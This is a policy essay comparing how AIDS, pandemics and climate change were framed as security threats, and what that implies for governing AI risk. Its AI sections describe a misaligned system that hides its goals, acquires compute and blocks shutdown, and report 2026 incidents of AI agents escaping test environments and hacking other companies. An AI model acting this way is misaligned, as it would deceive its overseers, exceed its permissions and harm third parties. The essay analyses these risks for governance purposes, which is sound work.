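In her article for Columbia SIPA, Arias argued that the Security Council's attention had dramatically increased funding for AIDS. She contrasted AIDS with malaria, tuberculosis and Ebola, which she said had not received the Council's attention. She was wrong about Ebola, but the correction supports her argument, since the Council took up Ebola in 2014 and billions of dollars followed. However, AIDS also differed from malaria in having new drugs and many patients in rich countries who campaigned for access to them.

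*Follow the money*, by Hailey Robertson of Georgetown University and colleagues, analyses more than $165 billion in health security assistance that donors paid from 2016 to 2022. It compares the years before and after COVID-19 began and covers seven outbreaks. WHO had declared an emergency in all seven, so the data cannot separate the effect of the declaration from that of the disease.

There is better evidence that security concerns change where aid goes. *Do Western donors increasingly use development aid to protect their own security* (Petrikova and Lazell, 2019) examined aid for resolving conflicts and building democracy. Among countries in conflict, donors favoured those that sent them many migrants or had many terrorist attacks. Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia received a great deal, while Chad and the Central African Republic received little. *Is development aid securitized* (Lazell and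 Petrikova, 2020), a later statistical study of British, American, Danish and Swedish aid, found that security concerns had the most significant effect on aid to countries without a conflict. Neither finding shows that donors gave more in total. Elbe had feared that aid for AIDS would follow donors' strategic interests, though PEPFAR largely avoided this.

The security label did not protect health aid from recent cuts. Health aid fell by 21 percent in 2025, and American health aid by about 67 percent, according to World Health Summit's *Without a comprehensive approach and investments in global health*. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms, puts the fall in all development aid from OECD members at 23 percent. The two figures measure different things, but they do not suggest that donors spared health. Military spending, by contrast, rose by 9.4 percent in 2024.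 According to the Lowy Institute, President Trump proposed a larger percentage cut to the Global Health Security Agenda in his first term than to international HIV/AIDS funding, at two-thirds compared with 17 percent. Congress resisted both cuts.

Experiments on public opinion also give limited support to the framing. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12,325 people in six European countries rated the same three energy policies. Half read an introduction about securing energy supplies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and half read one about floods and droughts. On a seven-point scale, average support was 4.79 with the energy introduction and 4.76 with the climate one, a difference that could easily be chance. The climate introduction raised support among people whose main concern was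 climate change and lowered it among those more concerned about immigration or the economy. Nobody rated the policies without an introduction, so the experiment cannot show whether either argument was better than none. In the United States, *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* (Gainous and Merry, 2022) tested three national security arguments and found that the one about dependence on foreign energy was the most persuasive.

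### How fast and visible the harm was

National governments tended to spend money when harm was fast and visible. They acted within weeks or months against SARS and COVID-19, and Congress paid for the Ebola response after nurses had caught the virus in Dallas. Soil erosion and warming were too slow to prompt the same response. Within American climate policy, repairs to military bases wrecked by hurricanes were also easier to fund than studies of future instability in Africa.

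AIDS does not fit this pattern, because people with HIV usually feel well for years. *Rethinking the conceptual terrain of AIDS scholarship* (Chazan, Brklacich and Whiteside, 2009) describes it as a "long-wave event" whose effects on a society can last for generations. The paper compares 27 years of research on AIDS and on climate change. Climate researchers had always tried to predict future harm, while AIDS researchers mostly reacted to each crisis as it came. Yet funding grew faster in the AIDS field. The paper compares ways of thinking and does not measure the effect of a security framing, but it suggests that forecasting a danger well is not enough to get governments to pay for preventing it.

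How fast a threat spreads does not explain cooperation either. COVID-19 spread at least as fast as SARS and did far more damage, but governments shared vaccines late and reluctantly.

### Whether a remedy existed

AIDS received much more money than climate change partly because a treatment existed. *Social movements and market transformations* (Kapstein and Busby, 2016) compares the two campaigns. More than a decade after activists began demanding treatment for poor countries, the basic drugs cost around $100 per patient a year, a hundredth of the original price, and nearly 13 million people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them. Over the same period, climate activists had little success in putting a price on carbon.

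Kapstein and Busby attribute the difference to the markets involved. They argue that campaigners do better when they need to change only a few products, a few companies sell those products worldwide, and legal rules such as patents keep prices high. A drug company can waive a patent, and generic manufacturers can then make the drug for much less. Nearly every industry uses fossil fuels, and no single company or government can make them unnecessary. The 1987 ozone treaty also fits this account, since a few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted. This explanation does not depend on a security framing. In an earlier book, which the Center for Global Development summarizes, Kapstein and Busby stressed the moral argument that access to AIDS drugs was a human right, along with falling prices and rising aid.

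A remedy encourages governments to spend, although most of the money for Ebola came before there was a proven vaccine or drug. COVID-19 is a more troubling case, because governments are less likely to share a remedy while supplies are short. Scientists developed a vaccine within a year, and governments then competed for it. A dose used in London was not available in Accra, whereas isolating a SARS patient in Toronto had taken nothing away from Hong Kong.

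### Whether a state could protect itself alone

Governments plausibly cooperate when they have no other way to protect their people, and the responses to SARS and COVID-19 support this. After SARS, every government needed early warning from abroad, but in early 2021 a rich country could protect itself by vaccinating its own people first. The evidence from Ebola is mixed, since many governments imposed travel restrictions, others sent help, and some did both.

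Climate change and AIDS both contradict the explanation that governments cooperate when they cannot protect themselves alone. No country can stop the warming alone, yet governments have not been eager to cooperate. Each country benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own, and a rich one can also build sea walls or strengthen its air bases. By 2000, rich countries had effective drugs for AIDS and little to fear from the African epidemic, but they still paid for treatment there.

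The explanation accounts for binding rules better if it includes how much governments must give up to cooperate. Governments accepted a duty to report outbreaks but resisted deep emission cuts and early vaccine sharing, which demand far more of them. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on SARS, the only case in which binding rules followed quickly.

### Whether the great powers agreed

The Security Council's record closely tracks whether its permanent members agreed. They all voted for the resolutions on AIDS and Ebola. Russia vetoed the climate draft, and a dispute between the United States and China delayed the COVID-19 resolution. Some of this follows from the Council's voting rules, because a permanent member that disagrees strongly enough can block a resolution. Nathan Sears based his broader theory of macrosecuritization on relations among the great powers.

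Agreement among the five permanent members explains less of what happened outside the Security Council. All five supported the Ebola resolution, but many governments still restricted travel. In 2020 the American government spent heavily on vaccines while it was quarrelling with China. In 2025, after the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO, the organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which has yet to take effect. If Russia had let the 2021 climate draft pass, it would have led to more reports and training but no new money.

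### Whether the evidence held up

The accuracy of the security claim does little to explain spending. The warnings that AIDS would ruin armies and topple states rested on weak evidence, as McInnes and others showed, yet funding kept growing after their criticism. The evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet was much stronger, but the Council never agreed on more than a statement about climate change, partly because speakers there had to show that it threatens peace, for which the evidence is weaker.

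Accuracy may matter more for how long the security label lasts. The Council let its meetings on AIDS lapse after researchers questioned its claims. Warner and Boas (2019), in *Securitization of climate change*, found that exaggeration can also backfire. Britain's Foreign Office presented climate change as a threat to survival to persuade other countries to act together. It had some success abroad but did not convince the large emerging BRICS economies, and it lost support at home. In the Netherlands, a state commission on flood protection used similar language to win support for expensive works. Support was almost universal at first but soon declined. In both cases, officials used dramatic language to promote fairly ordinary policies, and audiences became sceptical. Economic and political changes also contributed.

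SARS fits the explanation that sound evidence of danger leads to cooperation. But the evidence of danger was overwhelming for COVID-19, and it did not lead to fair sharing. Together, the two cases suggest that sound evidence is not sufficient for cooperation.

### How little the record can prove

Seven cases are too few to test five explanations. Several combinations of causes will fit the cases equally well, and judging one case differently can change the result. AIDS, for example, counts as a success if measured by money but a failure if measured by binding rules.

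The cases are also not independent. Kirk and McDonald note that each major outbreak since AIDS raised awareness of the danger and helped push health up the political agenda. The rules written after SARS governed the response to Ebola, and Niger cited the Council's COVID-19 resolutions when arguing for the climate draft. Some people, such as Sherri Goodman, took part in more than one case. The money for COVID-19 may therefore partly reflect what governments had learned from earlier outbreaks.

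Somebody made a security claim in every case, so the table has no row for a similar danger that nobody described as a security threat. A few comparisons partly fill this gap. British aid for AIDS rose although the government did not treat the disease as a threat to Britain, New Zealand locked down without talk of war, and governments protected the ozone layer through an ordinary treaty. Security framing is evidently not necessary for money, emergency measures or binding rules, and the Council's climate debates show that it is not sufficient either. It may still have helped in some cases, but that is much harder to test.

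Feldbaum credited the security framing with helping in Uganda and Thailand, but a leader who makes a disease a priority would probably achieve something however they framed it.

The broadest recent review, *How health securitisation shapes health system priorities* (Akhavein, Sheel and colleagues, 2025), draws on 51 publications with data from 27 countries. It links securitization to more funding, but also to mistrust of governments, heavy policing of poor districts and short-lived programmes. Akhavein and colleagues acknowledge that most of this literature starts from a critical view of securitization. They also inferred that a result could occur in places where no study had reported it, if the circumstances were similar. The review therefore helps explain how such harm comes about, but it cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs.

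A statistical study would have the same problem as the historians, because governments tend to call a disease a security threat when they also have other reasons to act, as they did with AIDS in 2000.

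## Whether AI risk is more like climate change or a pandemic

Governments usually found money more readily for fast, visible dangers such as SARS than for slow ones such as warming. AI researchers disagree about which kind of danger AI poses. Some fear a single catastrophe that could unfold within days, while others expect people to gradually lose influence over several decades, with no decisive moment. Governments would need different laws and institutions to prepare for each.

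### Creeping and acute crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Smaller events give warning of the threat, attention to it rises and falls, and authorities do too little to address it. An acute crisis, which the paper calls "fast-burning", begins suddenly and ends soon after authorities bring it under control, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Other crises begin suddenly and last for years, or build up for years and end quickly.

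SARS was an acute crisis that ended within eight months of the first known case. Climate change is a creeping crisis with no identifiable start date, and forest fires, hot summers and dying insects look like separate problems rather than parts of one crisis.

When a threat builds slowly, authorities have time to act but no deadline. If they deal with a symptom, such as a fire, attention may fade while the underlying danger grows. People may also depend on whatever causes the danger, such as cars or cheap antibiotics. And a politician who finally declares a crisis may be asked why nobody declared it earlier.

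Boin and colleagues also count COVID-19 as a creeping crisis. Experts had predicted a pandemic for years, and in early 2020 governments watched the virus cross border after border before they acted. A pandemic can therefore look slow or sudden, depending on whether one counts from the years of neglected preparation or from the first cases. The concept of a creeping crisis is still fairly new. The 2020 paper mostly poses questions for research, and Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard described their later book of case studies as a proof of concept.

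### How AI compares with each

| | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Weeks to months | Abilities grow within months; harm might take hours or decades |
| Visible trigger | Many separate disasters | A cluster of unexplained illness | Perhaps an attack or an escape; perhaps nothing |
| Who causes the harm | Nearly everyone who uses fossil fuels | A pathogen, spread by ordinary contact | A few developers, many users, possibly the AI systems themselves |
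| Who profits from the cause | Energy companies and most consumers | Almost nobody | Developers, investors and users |
| Reversibility | Very slow | Outbreaks usually end | A company can withdraw a model, but not one it has published |
| Whether one state can protect itself | Partly, by adapting | Partly, with border controls and vaccines | Partly, by securing its own systems |

AI risk most resembles climate change in that people profit from its source. Companies and their customers, including many people whom AI might later harm, benefit from it every day, so they have reason to resist limits on it. Governments fighting SARS, by contrast, faced no industry that earned money from the virus.

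Responsibility for AI is much more concentrated than responsibility for warming. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which should make rules easier to enforce, just as the small number of manufacturers helped the ozone treaty. This advantage shrinks when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then make copies that can't be recalled.

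A rich state can protect its banks and power grid against AI-assisted attacks, much as it can build sea walls. It has less protection against a pathogen designed abroad with AI, or a powerful AI system that escapes from a laboratory in a country with weaker rules.

### The case for a slow build-up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The risk is decisive if one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. It is accumulative if smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this accumulation to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but dangerous in total.

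Her main example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets collapse, and rioting spreads among people who no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society that these earlier problems had not already weakened might have restored the power and recovered.

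The scenario illustrates a mechanism but gives little evidence of how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test the idea with simulations and look for early warning signs. She also considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

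*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a sudden advance in AI, a hostile machine or a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Suppose an accounting firm replaces half its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. This is reasonable for the firm, and nobody would call it an emergency. If most employers did the same, governments would come to depend on AI companies for revenue and have less reason to listen to citizens. According to the paper, preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research.

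Testing each new model before release would not be enough, because the harm comes from the way many systems are used together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the work after release, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. That work is closer to labour and welfare policy than to emergency response.

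The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society with failing markets and power grids might also stop building data centres. In the Kulveit group's scenario, the economy could keep growing while most people lost influence over it.

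### The case for a sudden emergency

In the standard account of decisive risk, developers build an AI system far more capable than people and give it a goal that does not match what they want. The system acquires computing power and prevents anyone from turning it off, because both help it achieve almost any goal. Each gain makes the next one easier. If the system also behaved well until it was strong enough to resist, investigators might find nothing equivalent to an early outbreak, and in this respect the comparison with a pandemic may be too optimistic.

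Predicting an attack by people using AI requires less speculation about what goals AI systems will have. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported changing their drug-discovery software so that it looked for poisons. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and making such a chemical is much harder than designing it. If someone instead used AI to create and release a contagious pathogen, the result could be an actual pandemic, and the International Health Regulations would apply.

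In a 2024 paper, Akash Wasil and colleagues examined the US government's readiness for AI emergencies. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, fields in which officials prepare without knowing when a danger will arrive or exactly what form it will take. A useful plan for an escaped system would have to settle in advance who can order a company to shut it down and how much evidence that person needs, because officials could not easily work this out during the emergency.

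### What COVID-19 suggested about slow AI progress

Some researchers have found the idea of a slow "takeoff" reassuring, because if advanced AI arrived gradually, people would have time to learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger was real. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that they would use this time. She argued that governments had missed the same opportunities with COVID-19. They had not applied the lessons of SARS to a new virus, and many had wasted February 2020, when they could have stocked up on protective equipment and expanded testing. In March, some articles still described the disease as no worse than influenza.

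Krakovna called her conclusions fairly speculative, and readers who replied disagreed about the analogy. Some thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI takeoff, because it had raised many new problems, and they did not expect institutions to fail in the same way if AI developed slowly. Others answered that the world had seen many pandemics and had little excuse for being unprepared. Krakovna accepted that the comparison was uncertain, and suggested that the response in 2020 was most relevant to an AI crisis lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 to one lasting years.

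That distinction strengthens her argument, although she judged governments' record after SARS too harshly. China had built a faster reporting system, and WHO's members had adopted new rules. Officials in Wuhan still hid the outbreak and governments elsewhere still waited, so institutions can evidently learn from one crisis and yet act too late in the next.

### Two years of negotiation at AI's pace

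METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with answers that evaluators could check.

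After SARS, governments took roughly two years to adopt the new health rules. If AI kept up the same pace for 24 months, horizons would double 6.7 times, an increase of about a hundredfold. A horizon of 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, would become 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Diplomats who began negotiating about the first kind of system would finish when the second was available. The health rules then took another two years to come into force. Over the full four years, the trend would produce a ten-thousandfold increase, reaching tasks that would take one person more than a century, which is a good reason not to trust such projections very far ahead.

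Even the two-year figure needs careful reading. METR (2026) explained that the horizon measures how much human labour an AI system can replace at a 50 percent success rate, not how long the system can work by itself. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

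A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always mean the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

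AI models perform less impressively on ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

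These objections weaken any prediction of what AI will be able to do in two years, but they give less reason to think that governments can keep up. If the doubling time were twice as long, horizons would still grow about tenfold during a negotiation as fast as the one after SARS, which was unusually fast. The calculation does not measure danger, because a more capable system may be harmless or well controlled.

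### Whether a warning shot would prompt action

Many people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to change policy but not catastrophic. Political scientists use the similar term "focusing event" for an event that briefly draws the attention of the public and politicians. SARS was such an event, and led to changes in the health rules. Climate disasters have more often led governments to deal only with the effects of climate change. After a heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France in 2003, the government introduced a national plan for hot weather the next year, which protected old people but did nothing about the cause of the heat.

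A possible warning about AI came in November 2025. Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, breaking into a few, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. A committee of the House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but federal policy was moving away from regulation. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

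The incidents of July 2026 were stranger, because nobody had told the AI systems to attack their victims. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that during cybersecurity tests, their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Some people called this a warning shot, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

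In August, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents, and 22 sent questions to Anthropic. The lawmakers cited reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier OpenAI tests (Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill already before Congress (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, urged Congress to investigate with regulation in mind (Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*).

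At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the case had no merit but accepted that the breach was serious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate about similar risks across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

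The first ten weeks after the disclosure brought letters, a hearing and a lawsuit. WHO's member states endorsed its new methods within eleven weeks of its global alert about SARS, but by then SARS had killed more than 700 people. The political reaction to the AI incident was fairly strong given that the agents had killed nobody.

People also disagreed about what the July incidents meant. Gebru and Bender (2026), two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the real problem was poor security. In their view, talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. If they are right, ordinary liability and computer-crime law may be the best remedy. But if the incidents were early signs that companies cannot control their systems, fining them afterwards would not be enough. During SARS, by contrast, governments all accepted that a virus was killing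 people and that isolating patients worked.

SARS also came when officials had already been revising the health rules for years. An AI incident is more likely to change the law if a suitable bill is waiting, which made the FRONTIER Act a better option than a law drafted from scratch. Without such a bill, companies may isolate their tests better, as France improved its care of old people in hot weather, while the abilities that made the escape possible continue to grow.

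### Standing institutions and emergency plans

A slow danger calls for institutions that keep working after news coverage fades. For AI, they could track how many jobs and official decisions people have handed over to machines, and whether people can still overrule the results. They would need permanent staff and a budget that does not depend on public alarm. The UN climate convention has some of this permanence, since governments meet under it almost every year whether or not climate change is in the news. Yet climate change has worsened over the decades since the convention was adopted, which shows that a permanent institution can fail to stop a problem from growing.

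Officials have to make the main decisions about a sudden danger before it arrives. The 2005 health rules, for example, set an agreed trigger, with a short list of questions and a 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO. California adopted a trigger for AI in 2025, when it required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to warn an authority within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The law is less specific about what the state should do next. The threshold is also hard to set, because a low one would produce false alarms that people learn to ignore, and a high one could delay action as long as WHO delayed its Ebola declaration in 2014.

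AI may need to be treated like both climate change and a pandemic, because a slow build-up can make a sudden failure worse. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with a cyberattack that does so much damage because society is already fragile. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a hospital that uses AI to plan treatment and has gradually let go of the staff who used to do it. The government might then learn that the model is unsafe and have the legal power to switch it off. It could use that power only if somebody had kept enough people trained to run the hospital without the model during the years when it seemed to work well.

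## What the climate and disease record implies for AI

The hacking incidents of July 2026 led to an argument over whether governments should slow AI development. Much of that argument repeats earlier ones about climate change and disease: whose safety comes first, which warnings are accurate, and who should be in charge. The older cases suggest five lessons for AI, though each faces a serious objection.

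### The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not yet ask for a slowdown, so the letter was closer to a risk framing than to a demand for emergency measures.

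In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that more capable agents behaving like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

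President Trump preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed his one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and audits, let the government block the training or release of a model, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry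 shapes the rules for its own benefit.

### Whose security comes first

Governments that feared for their own populations spent heavily on COVID-19 vaccines and shared them late. The lesson for AI is to be clear about whether a policy protects one nation or everyone.

The political scientist Nathan Sears developed the fullest theory of this choice in his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In each of them, people who say that the danger threatens everyone compete with people who say that a rival state threatens the nation. If the second group wins, governments fear the rival more than the shared danger. Sears thought three variables decided which view would win:

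- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much power the people making security claims have over audiences at home, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

Sears studied three cases in detail. In the first, from 1942 to 1946, scientists and some politicians wanted international control of atomic energy. The American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because it would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working while barring the Soviet Union from building any. In the second, negotiations from 1968 to 1972 produced the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The third case was AI since 2014, which governments mostly treated as a source of national power.

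Amodei's proposals contain both views. He describes dangers to everyone, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also supports American export controls on AI chips. Sears's theory would predict that cooperation with China on these terms will be difficult. However, the American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

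A purer example of national securitization is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a matter of national security and that the United States must win the race to build it. The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, according to a critique that applied Sears's theory to it. More importantly, the critique casts doubt on the plan to gain a lead first and use it for safety later. A government that thinks its survival depends on being ahead may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. During the Cold War, American officials feared a "missile gap" when their country was leading. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might also attack before the new AI was ready.

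Readers disputed the critique. One objected that its argument seemed true by definition, because Sears counts a case as a failure only when states do too little about the danger. The critic admitted the wording was poor but stood by the historical pattern. The same reader also doubted that appeals to humanity could overcome political opposition, and thought national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI safety seriously.

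In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) give better reasons to doubt that national framing always does harm. A government that fears terrorists might require AI companies to keep their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, which would protect people in other countries too. A rule meant to stop China from stealing a model would also keep the model from criminals. They point out that states first gave up biological weapons out of national interest and negotiated the convention afterwards. If so, Sears's most successful case began with the kind of reasoning he distrusted. A measure should be judged by whether it makes other countries safer, as securing a model against theft does and racing to build a stronger one does not.

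*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent a career working on climate change, also warns against treating a rival as permanently hostile. The essay recalls that many climate campaigners once saw China as a wrecker, partly because it had refused binding targets. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. But it is still the largest emitter, and it had commercial reasons to sell solar panels, while it may have no such reasons to limit its AI. The example is therefore a good reason to keep negotiating, but not to trust promises without inspection.

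### Threat language and risk language

The same researchers also studied how American institutions talk about AI. They coded 25 texts from government bodies, scientific organizations and the news media, distinguishing risk framing from threat framing. In threat framing, the speaker names a danger to survival, often an adversary, and wants exceptional measures.

In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3 percent of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6 percent concerned militarization. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 3.3 percent concerned regulation and 10.7 percent concerned militarization, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, spoke for humanity in their statements but asked for risk management, which shows that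 speaking for humanity does not require emergency language.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk management allows more lasting and cooperative policy. This is plausible and resembles what happened with the International Health Regulations, but the study compared wording and did not measure its effects. A commission on national security would also naturally write more about adversaries than a general order would. The researchers acknowledge that risk framing can itself make people feel permanently insecure and accept constant monitoring.

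### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

Delay could make either framing less useful. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. When scientists invented them, people disagreed about whether the weapons endangered humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do.

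The article's other explanation is how people weigh rare disasters. Nuclear deterrence may make major wars less frequent, but it would make any major war that did happen far worse. The chance of disaster in any single year is fairly small, so each government can enjoy the benefits and leave most of the risk to later generations. Every later government faces the same choice, so each keeps the weapons until somebody uses them.

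AI could follow a similar path. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once savers own shares in AI companies and employers rely on their products, more people will oppose limits. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI may be a temporary danger. If researchers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want, much of the danger would end. The article's author doubts that researchers would solve this problem all at once or that it would stay solved. Nobody can yet say who is right, but either way it would be better to set limits before AI becomes indispensable.

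Setting limits on behalf of everyone is also risky. Sears had proposed making humanity's survival the aim of security policy. In response, *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) warned that somebody has to decide what humanity is and what it needs, and that "a global security elite" in already powerful countries could end up deciding. Talk of a common humanity can also hide that some people cause most of a danger while others suffer most of it. Hobson and Corry's argument is mainly conceptual, and they do not show this happening with AI. But India made nearly the same complaint about the Security Council's climate draft, so a proposal to govern AI for humanity will probably face it too.

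### Which claims about AI people can check

Researchers checked the claims that AIDS was ruining armies and creating a generation of violent orphans, and found that the evidence did not support many of them. People who warn about AI should therefore separate the claims that others can verify from those that rest only on argument.

Others could verify some of the claims, including that the July intrusion happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, and the evaluators at METR investigated. People can still disagree about the intrusion's main cause.

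Amodei worried that within six to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a group of such agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is hard to check because it concerns what agents could do. If no takeover happens, they may still have been capable of one. Evaluators could test part of the claim by giving agents an isolated copy of a large network to attack. Without such a test, critics may treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that he exaggerated, while supporters may say that better safeguards prevented the attack.

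The companies have the evidence for other claims, because only they know in detail how much AI speeds up their own research or how often their agents misbehave. On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking. Governments once kept data on HIV in their armies secret, so outsiders could not judge warnings based on those data. These cases support Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies, provided the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval.

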